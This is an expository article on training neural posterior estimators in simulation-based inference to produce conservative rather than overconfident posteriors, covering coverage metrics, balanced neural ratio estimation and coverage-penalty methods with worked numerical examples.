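# Training learned posterior estimators to be conservative rather than merely accurate

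## Learned posteriors, and what it means for one to be conservative

A learned posterior estimator is a neural network that takes in data and returns a posterior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities that could have produced those data. Scientists use these networks to fit computer simulations to observations, for example to infer the masses of two colliding black holes from a gravitational wave, or the infection rate of an epidemic from a snapshot of who is ill. The networks learn from simulated examples. When simulations are slow, there are few examples to train on, and the networks often return distributions that are too narrow and rule out values that are still plausible. Since 2021 there has been a small literature on training them to err on the wide side. In AI safety, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a related idea, a check that blocks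 an AI system's action when any plausible hypothesis gives it a high probability of harm.

### From a simulator to a posterior

*Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide to the field by Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), starts with a simulated ball throw. A program takes the angle of the throw and returns the distance the ball travels. The force is fixed, but the tailwind varies and the measurement is slightly off, so the same angle gives a different distance on each run. Inference means working backward from the distance to the angle, such as estimating the angle of a throw that landed at 13 meters.

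Bayesian statistics combines a prior and a likelihood. The prior, p(θ), describes beliefs about the angle θ before any measurement; in the guide it is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability density of a distance x for a given angle. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it integrates to one, which gives the posterior p(θ | x). For a distance of 13 meters, the posterior has two humps because a flat throw and a high lob can both reach that far, while a throw at an angle in between would go too far.

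For most scientific simulators, nobody can compute the likelihood, because that requires summing over every path the program's random events could have taken. Simulation-based inference only needs to run the program. It draws an angle from the prior, simulates the throw, stores the angle and the result as a pair, and repeats. The number of stored pairs is the simulation budget, which was 1,000 for the ball throw. A network trained on those pairs can then give posteriors for throws of 13, 15 or 16 meters in a single pass each, with no new simulations. Researchers call this "amortized" inference because one round of training serves every later observation.

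The network can take two main forms. In neural posterior estimation, it outputs a density q(θ | x) directly. A simple version outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution; a more flexible one uses a normalizing flow, which turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through a chain of invertible transformations. Training raises the average of log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs, which brings q closer to the true posterior p(θ | x). This works because the average of log p(θ | x) minus the average of log q(θ | x) equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the network's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. The network does not affect the first average, so raising the second lowers the divergence.

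Neural ratio estimation turns the task into classification. Half the training pairs are matched (an angle with the distance it produced) and half are shuffled (an angle with the distance from some other throw). The network outputs d(θ, x), its probability that a pair is matched. For the best possible classifier,

d(θ, x) = p(θ, x) / [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)], and so d / (1 − d) = p(θ | x) / p(θ).

The right-hand side is the posterior divided by the prior. An output of 0.9 means the observed distance makes this angle nine times as probable as it was under the prior, and an output of 0.5 means the distance leaves its probability unchanged. Multiplying the ratio by the prior gives the posterior density, but drawing samples from it requires another algorithm.

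### Measuring caution

A 95% credible region is a set of parameter values to which the posterior assigns 95% probability. Many sets qualify, and the usual choice is the smallest. For the 13-meter throw, that would be two separate ranges of angles.

If the posterior is only a network's approximation, its 95% region may contain the true value more or less often than 95% of the time. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) proposed judging estimators by this frequency, called the expected coverage. To measure it, one draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, has the network produce its 95% region, and checks whether the true value lies inside. The fraction of hits over thousands of repetitions gives the expected coverage at the 95% level. Doing the same for every level from 5% to 95% gives a curve of measured coverage against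 stated level.

An estimator is calibrated if its curve runs along the diagonal, conservative if the curve lies on or above the diagonal at every level, and overconfident if the curve dips below the diagonal anywhere. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) adopted this definition of conservative. The coverage AUC is the signed area between the curve and the diagonal. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means the estimator is conservative on balance, though its curve may still dip below the diagonal at some levels.

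Judged by coverage, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the prior is perfectly calibrated, even though it is useless. Its 95% region is the same set of angles whatever the distance, and the test draws its true angles from the prior, so 95% of them fall in that set by definition. The same holds at every other level.

Coverage should therefore be reported with a measure of how much an estimator has learned. This is usually the expected log posterior density, which is the average log density that the estimator gives to the true value on fresh simulations; higher is better. In *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Regier (2026) set up a problem with 200 unknown parameters for which the exact posterior is available. The prior and the exact posterior both get perfect scores on Regier's calibration measure, but their expected log densities are −283.79 and −122.84 nats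 (units of natural logarithm), respectively.

An example with normal distributions allows the measures to be compared. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 5, and the data narrow it to a true posterior with a standard deviation of 1, centered at zero. An estimator gets the center right but gives a standard deviation of s instead of 1, so its 95% interval is ±1.96s. With s = 0.8, the interval is ±1.57, which contains 88% of the true posterior. The estimator's expected log density is lower than the exact posterior's by ln s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2.

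| Estimator | Coverage of its 95% interval | Coverage AUC | Loss in expected log density (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, s = 1 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| s = 0.5 | 67.3% | −0.205 | 0.807 |
| s = 0.8 | 88.3% | −0.070 | 0.058 |
| s = 1.25 | 98.6% | +0.070 | 0.043 |
| s = 2 | 99.99% | +0.205 | 0.318 |
| Prior, standard deviation 5 | 95% | 0 | 1.609 |

At s = 0.8 the loss in log density looks negligible, but the share of true values outside the interval has more than doubled, from 5% to nearly 12%. Someone who checked only log density could easily miss this. Checking only coverage is not enough either, because it would not distinguish the prior from the exact posterior.

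Real networks show the same split. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) trained a posterior estimator and a ratio estimator on 10,000 runs of a falling-feather simulator, to infer the strength of gravity and the feather's drag coefficient from fall times. The posterior estimator was closer to the truth on average, with an expected log density of 1.55 compared with 0.897 for the ratio estimator. A calibration test then ranked each true value among draws from the estimated posterior and checked whether all ranks were equally common. It detected miscalibration in the posterior estimator (p = 0.000033) but not in the ratio estimator (p = 0.22). The ratio estimator's pass is weak evidence in its favor, because the test looked only at the product of gravity and drag.

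### Why training for accuracy can end in overconfidence

The training objective does not favor narrow posteriors. In the table above, halving the width raises the loss by 0.807 nats, while doubling it raises the loss by 0.318, so with unlimited simulations the objective would penalize overconfidence more than caution. Overconfidence becomes a problem when training uses an average over the few thousand available simulations in place of the average over all possible ones.

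A flexible network can exploit the substitution by concentrating density, at each training observation, on the one parameter value that generated it. The narrower the density, the higher the training score, with no upper limit. Regier contrasts this with ordinary regression, where large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. A network that outputs a standard deviation doesn't predict well after such a fit, because it can shrink that standard deviation to the smallest number the computer can store.

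Practitioners avoid that state by stopping training when the score on held-out simulations peaks. But a subtler form of the problem remains, because the network learns the center and width of its posteriors from the same examples. The same thing happens when we estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from five draws by maximum likelihood. The mean is fitted to those five draws, so on average they lie closer to it than new draws do. The fitted variance averages 0.8 times the true variance, while the squared distance from a new draw to the fitted mean averages 1.2 times the true variance. Regier proves more generally that the gap between average squared error on new data and on training data is twice the covariance between a training value and the center fitted to it. In the five-draw case, that gap is 0.4 times the true variance.

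Regier also followed the process through one training run, on the problem with 200 parameters and a budget of 10,000 simulations. The centers of the posteriors kept improving for 337 passes through the data, while the calibration of the widths got worse throughout. Early stopping selected pass 278, a compromise at which the centers were still improving and the widths were already too small.

The amount of overconfidence that remains after careful tuning varies. Regier's calibration score divides the squared error by the network's predicted variance, so 1 is right, anything above 1 is overconfident, and anything below 1 is too wide. Tuned networks with a normal output scored 1.10 on the 200-parameter problem, 1.51 on a harder one of the same size, and 1.01 on a problem with 20 parameters. Normalizing flows scored 0.98, 1.00 and 0.82 on the same three problems. On a task of reconstructing galaxies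 behind a gravitational lens, a flow scored 1.20. Training for accuracy on few simulations therefore often, but not always, produces overconfidence. According to Regier, this mechanism has little or no effect when simulation takes so little compute that every training step can use fresh pairs, or when there are few parameters relative to the number of simulations.

### How common the problem is

The broadest evidence still comes from Hermans and colleagues, who posted their study in October 2021 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in November 2022 under a milder title, *A Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* They tested seven algorithms. Two were the amortized estimators described above. Three were sequential methods, which focus on a single observation and use each round's provisional posterior to choose where to simulate next. The other two were forms of approximate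 Bayesian computation, an older technique that keeps the parameter values whose simulated data are close to the real data.

The seven tasks were SLCP, an artificial statistical problem; particle collisions; a queue; an epidemic on a grid; the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey; and two problems from astronomy. Budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each budget, the team trained five amortized estimators and measured coverage on at least 5,000 unseen cases. The other methods have to start again for every observation, so the team tested them on only 300 observations per budget. Even so, the evaluation took around 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for an amortized one, and the two astronomy tasks were not feasible.

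Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one task. Overconfidence was worse with small simulation budgets and with sequential and approximate methods, even though sequential methods are meant for small budgets. Hermans and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which one round's posterior wrongly excludes a region, the next round simulates little there, and the network never gets the data that would correct the error. Large budgets did not guarantee that a posterior would be conservative either. Averaging five networks raised coverage, but not always enough to prevent overconfidence.

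The study is limited in two ways. First, the "at least one task" result shows only what can happen, and on many combinations of task and budget the curves showed no problem. Second, the tasks had at most three unknown parameters, because finding credible regions on a grid takes too much computation with more. The team expected the same behavior or worse in higher dimensions but did not test it.

Small simulation budgets are realistic because some simulators are slow. In this benchmark, 1,000 simulations of the artificial puzzle took a fifth of a second on one processor core. The same number took almost 11 hours for stellar streams, the trails of stars that the Milky Way pulls out of star clusters. At that rate, the largest budget would take two months on one core.

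A newer comparison in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) updates part of this picture. It tested standard neural posterior estimation on four simulators at five budgets, with five training runs for each combination. The method was overconfident on SLCP and Lotka–Volterra, most of all at small budgets but also at larger ones. On the other two tasks, which have two and four parameters, the average curve stayed near the diagonal, though single runs sometimes strayed far from it. The method was severely overconfident on a real cosmology problem with two parameters and 900 compute-intensive simulations for training. The comparison does not revisit sequential methods or approximate Bayesian computation.

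Laplante and colleagues trained without early stopping to isolate the effect of the objective, which probably makes the standard method look worse than it would with careful training. But an estimator trained with early stopping can still be overconfident. *Reliable Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (2025), a study of the era when the first galaxies ionized the gas around them, tests a posterior estimator trained with a popular software package at its default settings, which include early stopping. On 500 mock observations, the true values of both parameters fell far out in the tails of the estimated posteriors much too often. This is one network on one problem, but its settings are the ones a scientist would use by default.

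### The case for erring wide

Hermans and colleagues prefer wide posteriors because of how scientists use them. In the tradition of Karl Popper, experiments can only rule theories out, not prove them. A posterior that is too narrow rules out values that may be true, and later research stops considering them, whereas the next experiment can still remove false values that a posterior that is too wide leaves in.

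Delaunoy and colleagues give the example of dark matter. In one large class of models, a single number, the thermal relic mass, separates cold dark matter (high values) from warm or hot dark matter (low values). An overconfident estimator that favors high values could therefore rule out the sterile neutrino, a much-studied candidate for warm dark matter, even though the data do not.

Measures of accuracy don't show whether an approximate posterior is too narrow or too wide. Hermans and colleagues construct two approximations to the same posterior, one too narrow and one too wide, and train a classifier to distinguish samples of each from samples of the exact posterior. It separates both equally well, scoring 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the worked example above, a parameter value 1.8 standard deviations from the center falls inside the exact 95% interval and the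 wide one (s = 1.25), but outside the narrow one (s = 0.8).

The argument for wide posteriors rests on approximation error. If the posterior were exact, the decision rule could account for wrongful rejection of a theory being the worse mistake, and there would be no need to widen the posterior. Delaunoy sets out such a rule, which keeps a hypothesis as long as its probability times the loss from wrongly rejecting it is at least the probability of the alternative times the loss from wrongly keeping it. If the loss from wrongful rejection is 19 times as large, the rule rejects the hypothesis only when its probability drops below 5%. But if a network gives 2% where the exact posterior would give 7%, the rule rejects a hypothesis it should keep, and the person applying it has no way of noticing. Since the network will be wrong by some unknown amount, it is better for it to err in the direction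 that does less damage.

Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence, but how much less depends on the setting. Failing to rule out a false parameter value is a mere delay only if there will be another experiment and someone can pay for it. Regier, who aims for calibration rather than caution, says that underconfidence is acceptable in some applications and not in others.

Hermans and colleagues argue that posterior estimators should produce regions wider than necessary at any simulation budget, but their argument sets no limit on the width. The prior already satisfies the formal definition of a conservative estimator, and a posterior as wide as the prior adds no information. In the worked example, a posterior 25% too wide loses 0.043 of the 1.609 nats of information in the data, and one twice as wide as it should be loses 0.318, a fifth of the total. Laplante and colleagues criticize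 earlier conservative methods for using penalties that widen posteriors without guaranteeing that the result will still be informative.

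## Balancing: a penalty that pulls overconfident estimators towards the prior

Balancing is the earliest of these penalties. Delaunoy and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for ratio estimators, and a 2023 follow-up extended it to networks that output a density. It takes a few extra lines of training code and no extra simulations. On most benchmarks tried so far, it has made overconfident estimators conservative, with some loss of information, but its theory does not guarantee that result.

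### From a classifier to a ratio

The shuffled pairs that a ratio estimator trains on require no extra simulations. A common way to make them is to permute the observations within each training batch, as in the genetics study *Detection of local recombination and mutation hotspots in bacterial genomes* (2026).

A given pair (θ, x) turns up among the matched pairs with density p(θ, x) and among the shuffled pairs with density p(θ) p(x). Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log d̂ over matched pairs plus the average of −log(1 − d̂) over shuffled pairs. Here d̂ is the network's output, and d without the hat will stand for the best possible output. The pair (θ, x) contributes

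−p(θ, x) log d̂ − p(θ) p(x) log(1 − d̂)

to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to d̂ to zero gives p(θ, x) / d̂ = p(θ) p(x) / (1 − d̂). Now write r for p(θ, x) / [p(θ) p(x)], which equals the posterior divided by the prior. The solution is

d = r / (1 + r), or equivalently r = d / (1 − d).

A trained network only approximates d. With few simulations, its outputs tend to be too extreme, which makes the ratios computed from them too extreme as well.

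### The balance condition and two theorems

Let E₁ be the average over matched pairs and E₀ the average over shuffled pairs. Delaunoy and colleagues call a classifier balanced if

E₁[d̂] + E₀[d̂] = 1.

The best classifier, d, meets this condition. The left-hand side is the integral of [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)] d̂ over all pairs. Since d equals p(θ, x) divided by the bracketed sum, substituting d for d̂ gives the integral of p(θ, x), which is 1. Requiring balance during training therefore does not rule out the best classifier. It also allows a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every pair, which implies a posterior equal to the prior.

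Two theorems describe every balanced classifier:

E₁[d / d̂] ≥ 1 and E₀[(1 − d) / (1 − d̂)] ≥ 1.

The first theorem holds because, if d̂ is balanced, the function m = [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)] d̂ is never negative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability density. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(θ, x) to m is E₁[log(p(θ, x) / m)], which equals E₁[log(d / d̂)] because p(θ, x) divided by the bracketed sum is d. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so E₁[log(d / d̂)] is at least 0. By Jensen's inequality, log E₁[d / d̂] is at least E₁[log(d / d̂)], so E₁[d / d̂] is at least 1. The second theorem follows in the same way with 1 − d̂ in place of d̂, because the bracketed sum integrates to 2, so its product with 1 − d̂ integrates to 2 − 1 = 1.

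Roughly, a balanced classifier tends to give the correct label, matched or shuffled, a lower probability than the best classifier would. Its outputs lean towards 0.5, its ratios towards 1 and its posteriors towards the prior. Delaunoy and colleagues argue that the balanced estimate will be lower than the exact posterior where the exact posterior is above the prior, and higher where the exact posterior is below the prior. The estimate would then lie between the prior and the exact posterior.

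That last step assumes that the inequalities hold for each observation separately, but the proofs establish them only on average over all observations. The proofs do apply beyond simulators, to any classifier with two equally weighted classes, including one that predicts whether an action would do harm.

### A two-value example

A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal prior probability, and the observation x equals θ with probability 0.8. The exact posterior assigns probability 0.8 to the value that equals x and 0.2 to the other. The ratio of posterior to prior, r, is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when θ and x agree and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when they disagree. The best classifier outputs r/(1 + r), which is 1.6/2.6 = 0.615 for agreeing pairs and 0.4/1.4 = 0.286 for disagreeing ones.

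Eighty percent of the matched pairs agree, as do half of the shuffled pairs. The balance sum is therefore 1.3 times the classifier's output for agreeing pairs plus 0.7 times its output for disagreeing pairs. For the best classifier, these two terms are 0.8 and 0.2, so the sum is exactly 1.

An estimator that reports 0.95 instead of 0.8 has outputs of 0.655 for agreeing pairs and 0.091 for disagreeing pairs, and its balance sum is only 0.915. Its main error is on the disagreeing pairs. A fifth of the matched pairs disagree, but the estimator gives disagreement a probability of only 0.05. An underconfident estimator that reports 0.6 has a balance sum of 1.020.

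The table also lists the balancing penalty, λ times the squared difference between the balance sum and 1, at the usual regularization weight of λ = 100. The last column shows how far the ordinary cross-entropy is above its minimum.

| Reported probability that θ equals x | Output, agreeing pair | Output, disagreeing pair | Balance sum | Penalty at λ = 100 | Excess cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
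| 0.5 (the prior) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.444 | 1.020 | 0.04 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 (exact) | 0.615 | 0.286 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.655 | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.72 | 0.113 |

With exact averages, the ordinary loss is already higher for both mistakes, as it should be. The penalty multiplies the total loss from reporting 0.95 by about seven and nearly doubles the loss from reporting 0.6. Reporting the prior incurs no penalty, so only the cross-entropy keeps the network from settling on the prior.

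### Balanced and still overconfident

A classifier that outputs 0.70 for agreeing pairs and 0.129 for disagreeing ones is exactly balanced, because its balance sum is 0.91 + 0.09 = 1. Its ratios are 2.33 and 0.148, and multiplying them by the prior gives 1.167 and 0.074. These add up to 1.24, so they are not a proper posterior. A user would rescale them to add up to 1, as Delaunoy and colleagues did on a grid of parameter values in their experiments. After rescaling, the larger probability is 0.94, but its true value is 0.8.

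The first theorem still holds for this classifier. On agreeing pairs, which make up 80% of the matched pairs, d / d̂ is 0.88, so the classifier is overconfident. On the other 20% the quotient is 2.22, which raises the average to 1.15. A few large quotients can therefore satisfy the inequality even when most pairs violate it.

This loophole doesn't exist for a network that outputs a proper density, since its probabilities already sum to 1. But the balance sum is computed over all observations together, so errors on different observations can still cancel. Suppose each observation also carries an irrelevant tag with three equally common values. An estimator that outputs 0.9 for one tag and 0.65 for the other two has a balance sum of 0.9995. The penalty is almost zero even though a third of the posteriors are overconfident.

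Both estimators have a higher cross-entropy than the exact posterior, so training on plenty of data would not produce either of them. But they show that balance alone does not imply conservative posteriors. Delaunoy makes the same point in the thesis and treats the theorems as intuition rather than a guarantee, because they hold only in expectation, they are not statements about coverage, and an average of quotients is not the same as a quotient of averages. A trained network is also rarely balanced exactly, and when it isn't, the theorems do not apply even on average.

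### The loss and the training step

Balanced neural ratio estimation (BNRE) trains the classifier on

cross-entropy + λ (E₁[d̂] + E₀[d̂] − 1)².

Each training step draws a batch of n pairs, half matched and half shuffled, and computes the cross-entropy on it. To get the penalty, the program adds the network's mean output on the matched half to its mean output on the shuffled half, subtracts 1, squares the result and multiplies by λ. An optimizer then adjusts the network's weights to lower the sum of the cross-entropy and the penalty. The cross-entropy already requires the network's outputs, so the penalty adds almost no computing time.

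sbi, an open-source toolkit for simulation-based inference, includes BNRE with a default weight of 100. Its documentation describes the penalty as encouraging equal average outputs for matched and shuffled pairs. The code does something else, and correctly so: it makes the two averages sum to 1. In the two-value example the best classifier averages 0.549 on matched pairs and 0.451 on shuffled ones. There is also a trap for anyone who carries λ from the formula to the software. Both sbi and the published algorithm average the cross-entropy over all pairs in the batch, which halves it relative to the formula, so a weight of 100 in the code acts like 200 in the formula.

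The algebra so far has used exact averages, which a training set does not provide. The proof that the best classifier is balanced works for any collection of pairs, including the training set itself. Suppose that x equals θ in 95% of the training pairs. The classifier that fits those pairs best outputs 0.95, and its balance sum on them is exactly 1. Even a network that memorized every matched pair could be balanced on its own training data. A penalty computed over the whole training set at once would therefore not detect this kind of overfitting.

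Small batches change the picture. The average of a squared estimate is the square of its average plus its variance, so over many batches the penalty comes to

λ (balance sum − 1)² + λ × (variance of d̂ on matched pairs + variance of d̂ on shuffled pairs) / (n/2),

if the two halves of the batch are independent. The variance term vanishes only when the output is constant for each kind of pair. Whenever the two kinds overlap, that pulls the outputs together, and the only balanced constant is 0.5, the prior. This pull remains even when the estimator is exact and simulations are unlimited. In the two-value example, with the loss as written above and batches of 256, the classifier with the lowest expected loss at λ = 100 reports 0.74 instead of 0.8. The cost is small, about 0.01 nats of log density. At λ = 1,000 the figure is 0.57, close to the prior's 0.5.

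Delaunoy and colleagues say this noise is why very large weights impair training. They used batches of 256 throughout, so their experiments do not show how much of the benefit at ordinary weights comes from the balance condition and how much from the noise. The calculation also suggests that a weight tuned for one batch size may not suit another.

### The 2022 experiments

The evidence for BNRE is mainly empirical. Delaunoy and colleagues compared it with ordinary ratio estimation on six of the seven tasks from the earlier survey of overconfidence, leaving out the stellar streams. Simulation budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072, doubling at each step. For each combination of task, budget and method, they trained five networks for 500 passes through the data, with λ = 100 throughout. They then measured coverage on 10,000 unseen simulations at levels from 5% to 95%.

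Ordinary ratio estimation was often overconfident, mostly at small budgets, and improved with more data. BNRE's average coverage curve was on or above the diagonal for every task at every budget. Its coverage AUC shrank towards zero as the budget grew but stayed positive, whereas the ordinary method's AUC approached zero from above on some tasks and from below on others.

These curves are averages over five networks. An average can be conservative even when one of the networks is not, and a scientist usually trains and uses only one. As in the earlier survey, no task had more than three parameters to infer, so the experiments could not show whether balancing helps with dozens.

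At small simulation budgets, balancing lowered the expected log posterior density. BNRE still did better than the prior, and its gap with the ordinary method closed as the number of simulations rose. To explain the loss, the researchers split the average squared distance between posterior draws and the true value into the spread of the posterior around its mean and the squared distance of that mean from the truth. Balancing increased the spread, as intended, but also moved the means slightly further from the truth. Both differences faded with larger budgets.

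Balancing thus offers the most valuable protection when the budget is small, but that is also when it loses the most information. With a large budget, it loses little information but is less needed.

### Choosing the weight

How much information an estimator loses through balancing depends on λ. Delaunoy and colleagues studied this on the Weinberg task, where the goal is to infer Fermi's constant from the scattering angles in simulated particle collisions. With a fixed budget of 1,024 simulations, they trained five networks at each of a range of λ values from 1 to 32,768.

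On Weinberg, the posteriors stayed narrow, overconfident and off-center at small weights. The coverage AUC turned positive at a weight of about 25, which means the posteriors were no longer overconfident on balance. They kept widening at larger weights, and from about 1,000 they collapsed to the prior. The team recommends starting with a small weight and raising it until the estimator becomes conservative. They suggest 100 as a default, which worked on all their tasks.

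Someone who follows this recipe also has to watch the expected log density, because coverage alone would not reveal a collapse to the prior.

Tuning the weight also requires simulations. The team had 10,000 test cases, nearly ten times as many as the 1,024 training pairs, but a scientist with a slow simulator will not have that many. With 100 test cases, the measured coverage of an exact 95% region varies by about 2 percentage points from one test set to the next, and each case set aside for testing is one fewer for training. The sbi documentation warns that the weight needs careful tuning for each problem, and this is hardest with the small simulation budgets where balancing is most useful.

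### Balancing networks that output a density

Most applied work uses normalizing flows that output the posterior directly, not ratio estimators. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, therefore carried the idea over. Any network that gives a posterior density q(θ | x) implies a classifier. Dividing q by the prior gives a ratio, and the formula d = r / (1 + r) turns it into

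d̂ = q(θ | x) / [q(θ | x) + p(θ)].

Balanced neural posterior estimation (BNPE) trains a flow on its usual objective plus the balance penalty computed from this d̂. The penalty requires evaluating the density on shuffled pairs as well as matched ones, which ordinary posterior estimation does not. BNRE-C applies the same penalty to contrastive ratio estimation, in which a network is given an observation with several candidate parameter values (five in these experiments) and learns which of them, if any, produced it.

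The 2023 work also gave a simpler interpretation of the penalty. In the classification task, half of all pairs are matched. The classifier's average output over all pairs is half the balance sum, so balance means that the average predicted probability of "matched" is one half. A weather forecaster meets the same kind of condition if the average forecast probability of rain equals the share of days on which it rains. In the two-value example, the estimator that reports 0.95 has an average output of 0.458, which is below one half.

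The squared term in the penalty is the chi-squared divergence between the true label frequencies (½, ½) and the predicted ones (w, 1 − w). That divergence adds up the squared differences, each divided by the true frequency, which gives 4(w − ½)² = (2w − 1)², where 2w is the balance sum. The ordinary cross-entropy already penalizes errors in these overall frequencies, along with a classifier's other errors, and balancing puts extra weight on that one component. The balance condition is weak because it constrains only the overall frequencies. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every day satisfies it, and so does one whose errors on different days cancel out.

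Delaunoy and colleagues used five tasks, again with five networks per budget and λ = 100, and reported medians. The balanced versions tended to be conservative on four tasks: SLCP, Weinberg, the epidemic on a grid and the predator–prey model. They had lower log densities than the unbalanced versions at small budgets and similar ones at large budgets. On SLCP, the balanced flow still gave visibly wider posteriors than the unbalanced one, which the team attributes to the flow's architecture.

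Flows were harder to balance than classifiers. On SLCP and Weinberg, their balance error stayed high when simulations were few. The team hypothesizes that this is because a flow has to learn the shape of the prior as part of its density, whereas a ratio estimator multiplies its output by the known prior. A classifier that has learned nothing can be balanced by outputting 0.5, but an untrained flow may be far from both the prior and the posterior.

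Their remedy is to start the flow at the prior, which is balanced because q = p(θ) makes every output 0.5. They added a fixed step at the end of the flow that maps a normal distribution onto the task's uniform prior, and initialized the earlier, trainable steps close to the identity so that they change almost nothing at first. Exact identity would require setting all the relevant network weights to zero, which makes learning harder, so they set the biases to zero and divided the usual starting weights by five. This reduced the balance error at low simulation budgets, and with enough simulations the flow still moved away from the prior and became informative. The fixed step also keeps the posterior within the range the prior allows, whereas ordinary flows can put probability outside it, a problem known as leakage.

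Balancing failed on the fifth task, Two Moons, where every method was overconfident with or without it. The simulator has two parameters and draws a single point from a crescent, and the posterior is two separate crescents. The study does not explain the failure and reports results only for a weight of 100 on this task.

One possible reason is that balance becomes less sensitive to overconfidence as the data become more informative. For example, an estimated posterior might be normal with half the correct standard deviation, under a flat prior whose edges we ignore. If the prior is 20 correct standard deviations wide, the balance sum is 0.80 and the penalty at λ = 100 is 3.9. If it is 1,000 wide, the sum is 0.92 and the penalty is 0.6. The classifier compares each parameter value with the prior, so under a very wide prior even a value far out in the tail of the posterior is classified as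 a good match. The crescents in Two Moons are thin compared with the prior, so the penalty may have been too weak there. Training with a larger λ would test this.

### Models that cannot use it

Computing the implied classifier requires the value of q(θ | x) at given pairs. Diffusion models and other score-based methods learn to turn noise into posterior samples and do not supply that value directly, so the program cannot compute the balance sum. Delaunoy considers this limitation worth addressing because such models are good at high-dimensional problems. Addressing it would require a version of the balance condition that uses only samples.

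Methods that give the posterior only up to an unknown factor have a different problem. These include networks that learn the likelihood and an older contrastive form of ratio estimation. Rescaling removes the unknown factor from the posterior, but the factor still affects balance. If both ratios in the two-value example were twice as large, the rescaled posterior would still be exactly 0.8, but the balance sum would be 1.30 and the penalty 9.1. Balancing could then push a correct estimator away from the right answer.

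### Use in practice

When Delaunoy completed the thesis in December 2024, most applied papers that reported overconfidence left their algorithm unchanged, and methods designed for conservative posteriors were not widely used outside methodological research.

*Reliable Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (González-Hernández, Wolfson and Hennawi, 2025), the study whose default posterior estimator turned out overconfident, also applies BNRE. It uses observations of distant quasars to infer how far ionizing photons travel on average and what fraction of the quasars' light gets through the gas on the way. The standard analysis assumes that the measured statistics follow a multivariate normal distribution, and astronomers already simulate many mock observations for each combination of parameters to apply it. The team trained BNRE with the sbi toolkit on 500 of these existing mocks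 for each of 557 combinations, 278,500 in total, so they needed no new simulations.

On 500 test observations, the standard analysis gave overconfident or biased posteriors, while BNRE's coverage was close to ideal. The result did not depend much on the weight. At λ = 10 the posteriors for the transmitted light were slightly too narrow, and at λ = 1,000 slightly too wide. Unlike on Weinberg, the posteriors did not collapse to the prior. This fits the calculation above, in which batch noise matters less when matched and shuffled pairs are easy to tell apart, but the two studies differ in other ways, including a far larger training set here. Training BNRE took 1.2 hours of processor time, compared with 7.9 for the posterior estimator.

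This is good evidence that BNRE can work on a real problem with default settings, but weak evidence that balancing itself helps, because the team did not train an ordinary ratio estimator on the same data. With so many training pairs, an unbalanced classifier might have done as well, since the ordinary method became more reliable with more simulations in the 2022 experiments. The comparison with the flow does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two networks differ in many other ways. González-Hernández and colleagues expect that a tuned or balanced flow could do about as well as BNRE.

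Some ratio estimators are still trained without balancing. *Detection of local recombination and mutation hotspots in bacterial genomes* (November 2026) includes a ratio estimator trained on the ordinary loss among the methods it benchmarks.

Balancing is least suited to the smallest simulation budgets, where Delaunoy found that enforcing the balance condition through a penalty can be problematic. Delaunoy also writes in the thesis that a penalty on coverage itself would be more desirable, since coverage is what users care about, but estimating coverage for every batch takes more computation than checking balance.

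## Penalizing poor coverage during training

Delaunoy had already helped to develop a penalty on coverage itself before calling for one. Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, added this penalty to the training loss of ratio estimators and normalizing flows, and named the resulting methods CalNRE and CalNPE. In their benchmarks, most of the penalized estimators were conservative, and CalNRE usually lost less information than balancing did. Independent tests in 2026 gave more mixed results, and the method's formal guarantee does not apply to training on a limited set of simulations.

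### From tail masses to a penalty

Finding a credible region for every observation takes too long to repeat at each training step, so Falkiewicz and colleagues use the tail mass instead. For a true value θ* and the observation x it produced, the tail mass u is the estimated posterior probability of all parameter values with a lower density than θ*. It is 1 if θ* is at the peak of the estimated posterior and close to 0 if θ* is far into the tail.

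The true value is inside the 95% credible region exactly when the tail mass u is at least 0.05, and inside the 50% region exactly when u is at least 0.5. A calibrated estimator therefore has tail masses spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident estimator has too many small tail masses.

Each training step computes the penalty in four stages:

1. For each of the N pairs in the batch, draw L parameter values θⱼ from the prior, and evaluate the estimated posterior density q at each of them and at θ*.
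2. Estimate the tail mass as û = Σ wⱼ 1[q(θⱼ | x) < q(θ* | x)] / Σ wⱼ, with weights wⱼ = q(θⱼ | x) / p(θⱼ). The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.
3. Sort the N estimates from smallest to largest.
4. Subtract the i-th smallest estimate from i/N, square the gap, and average over the batch.

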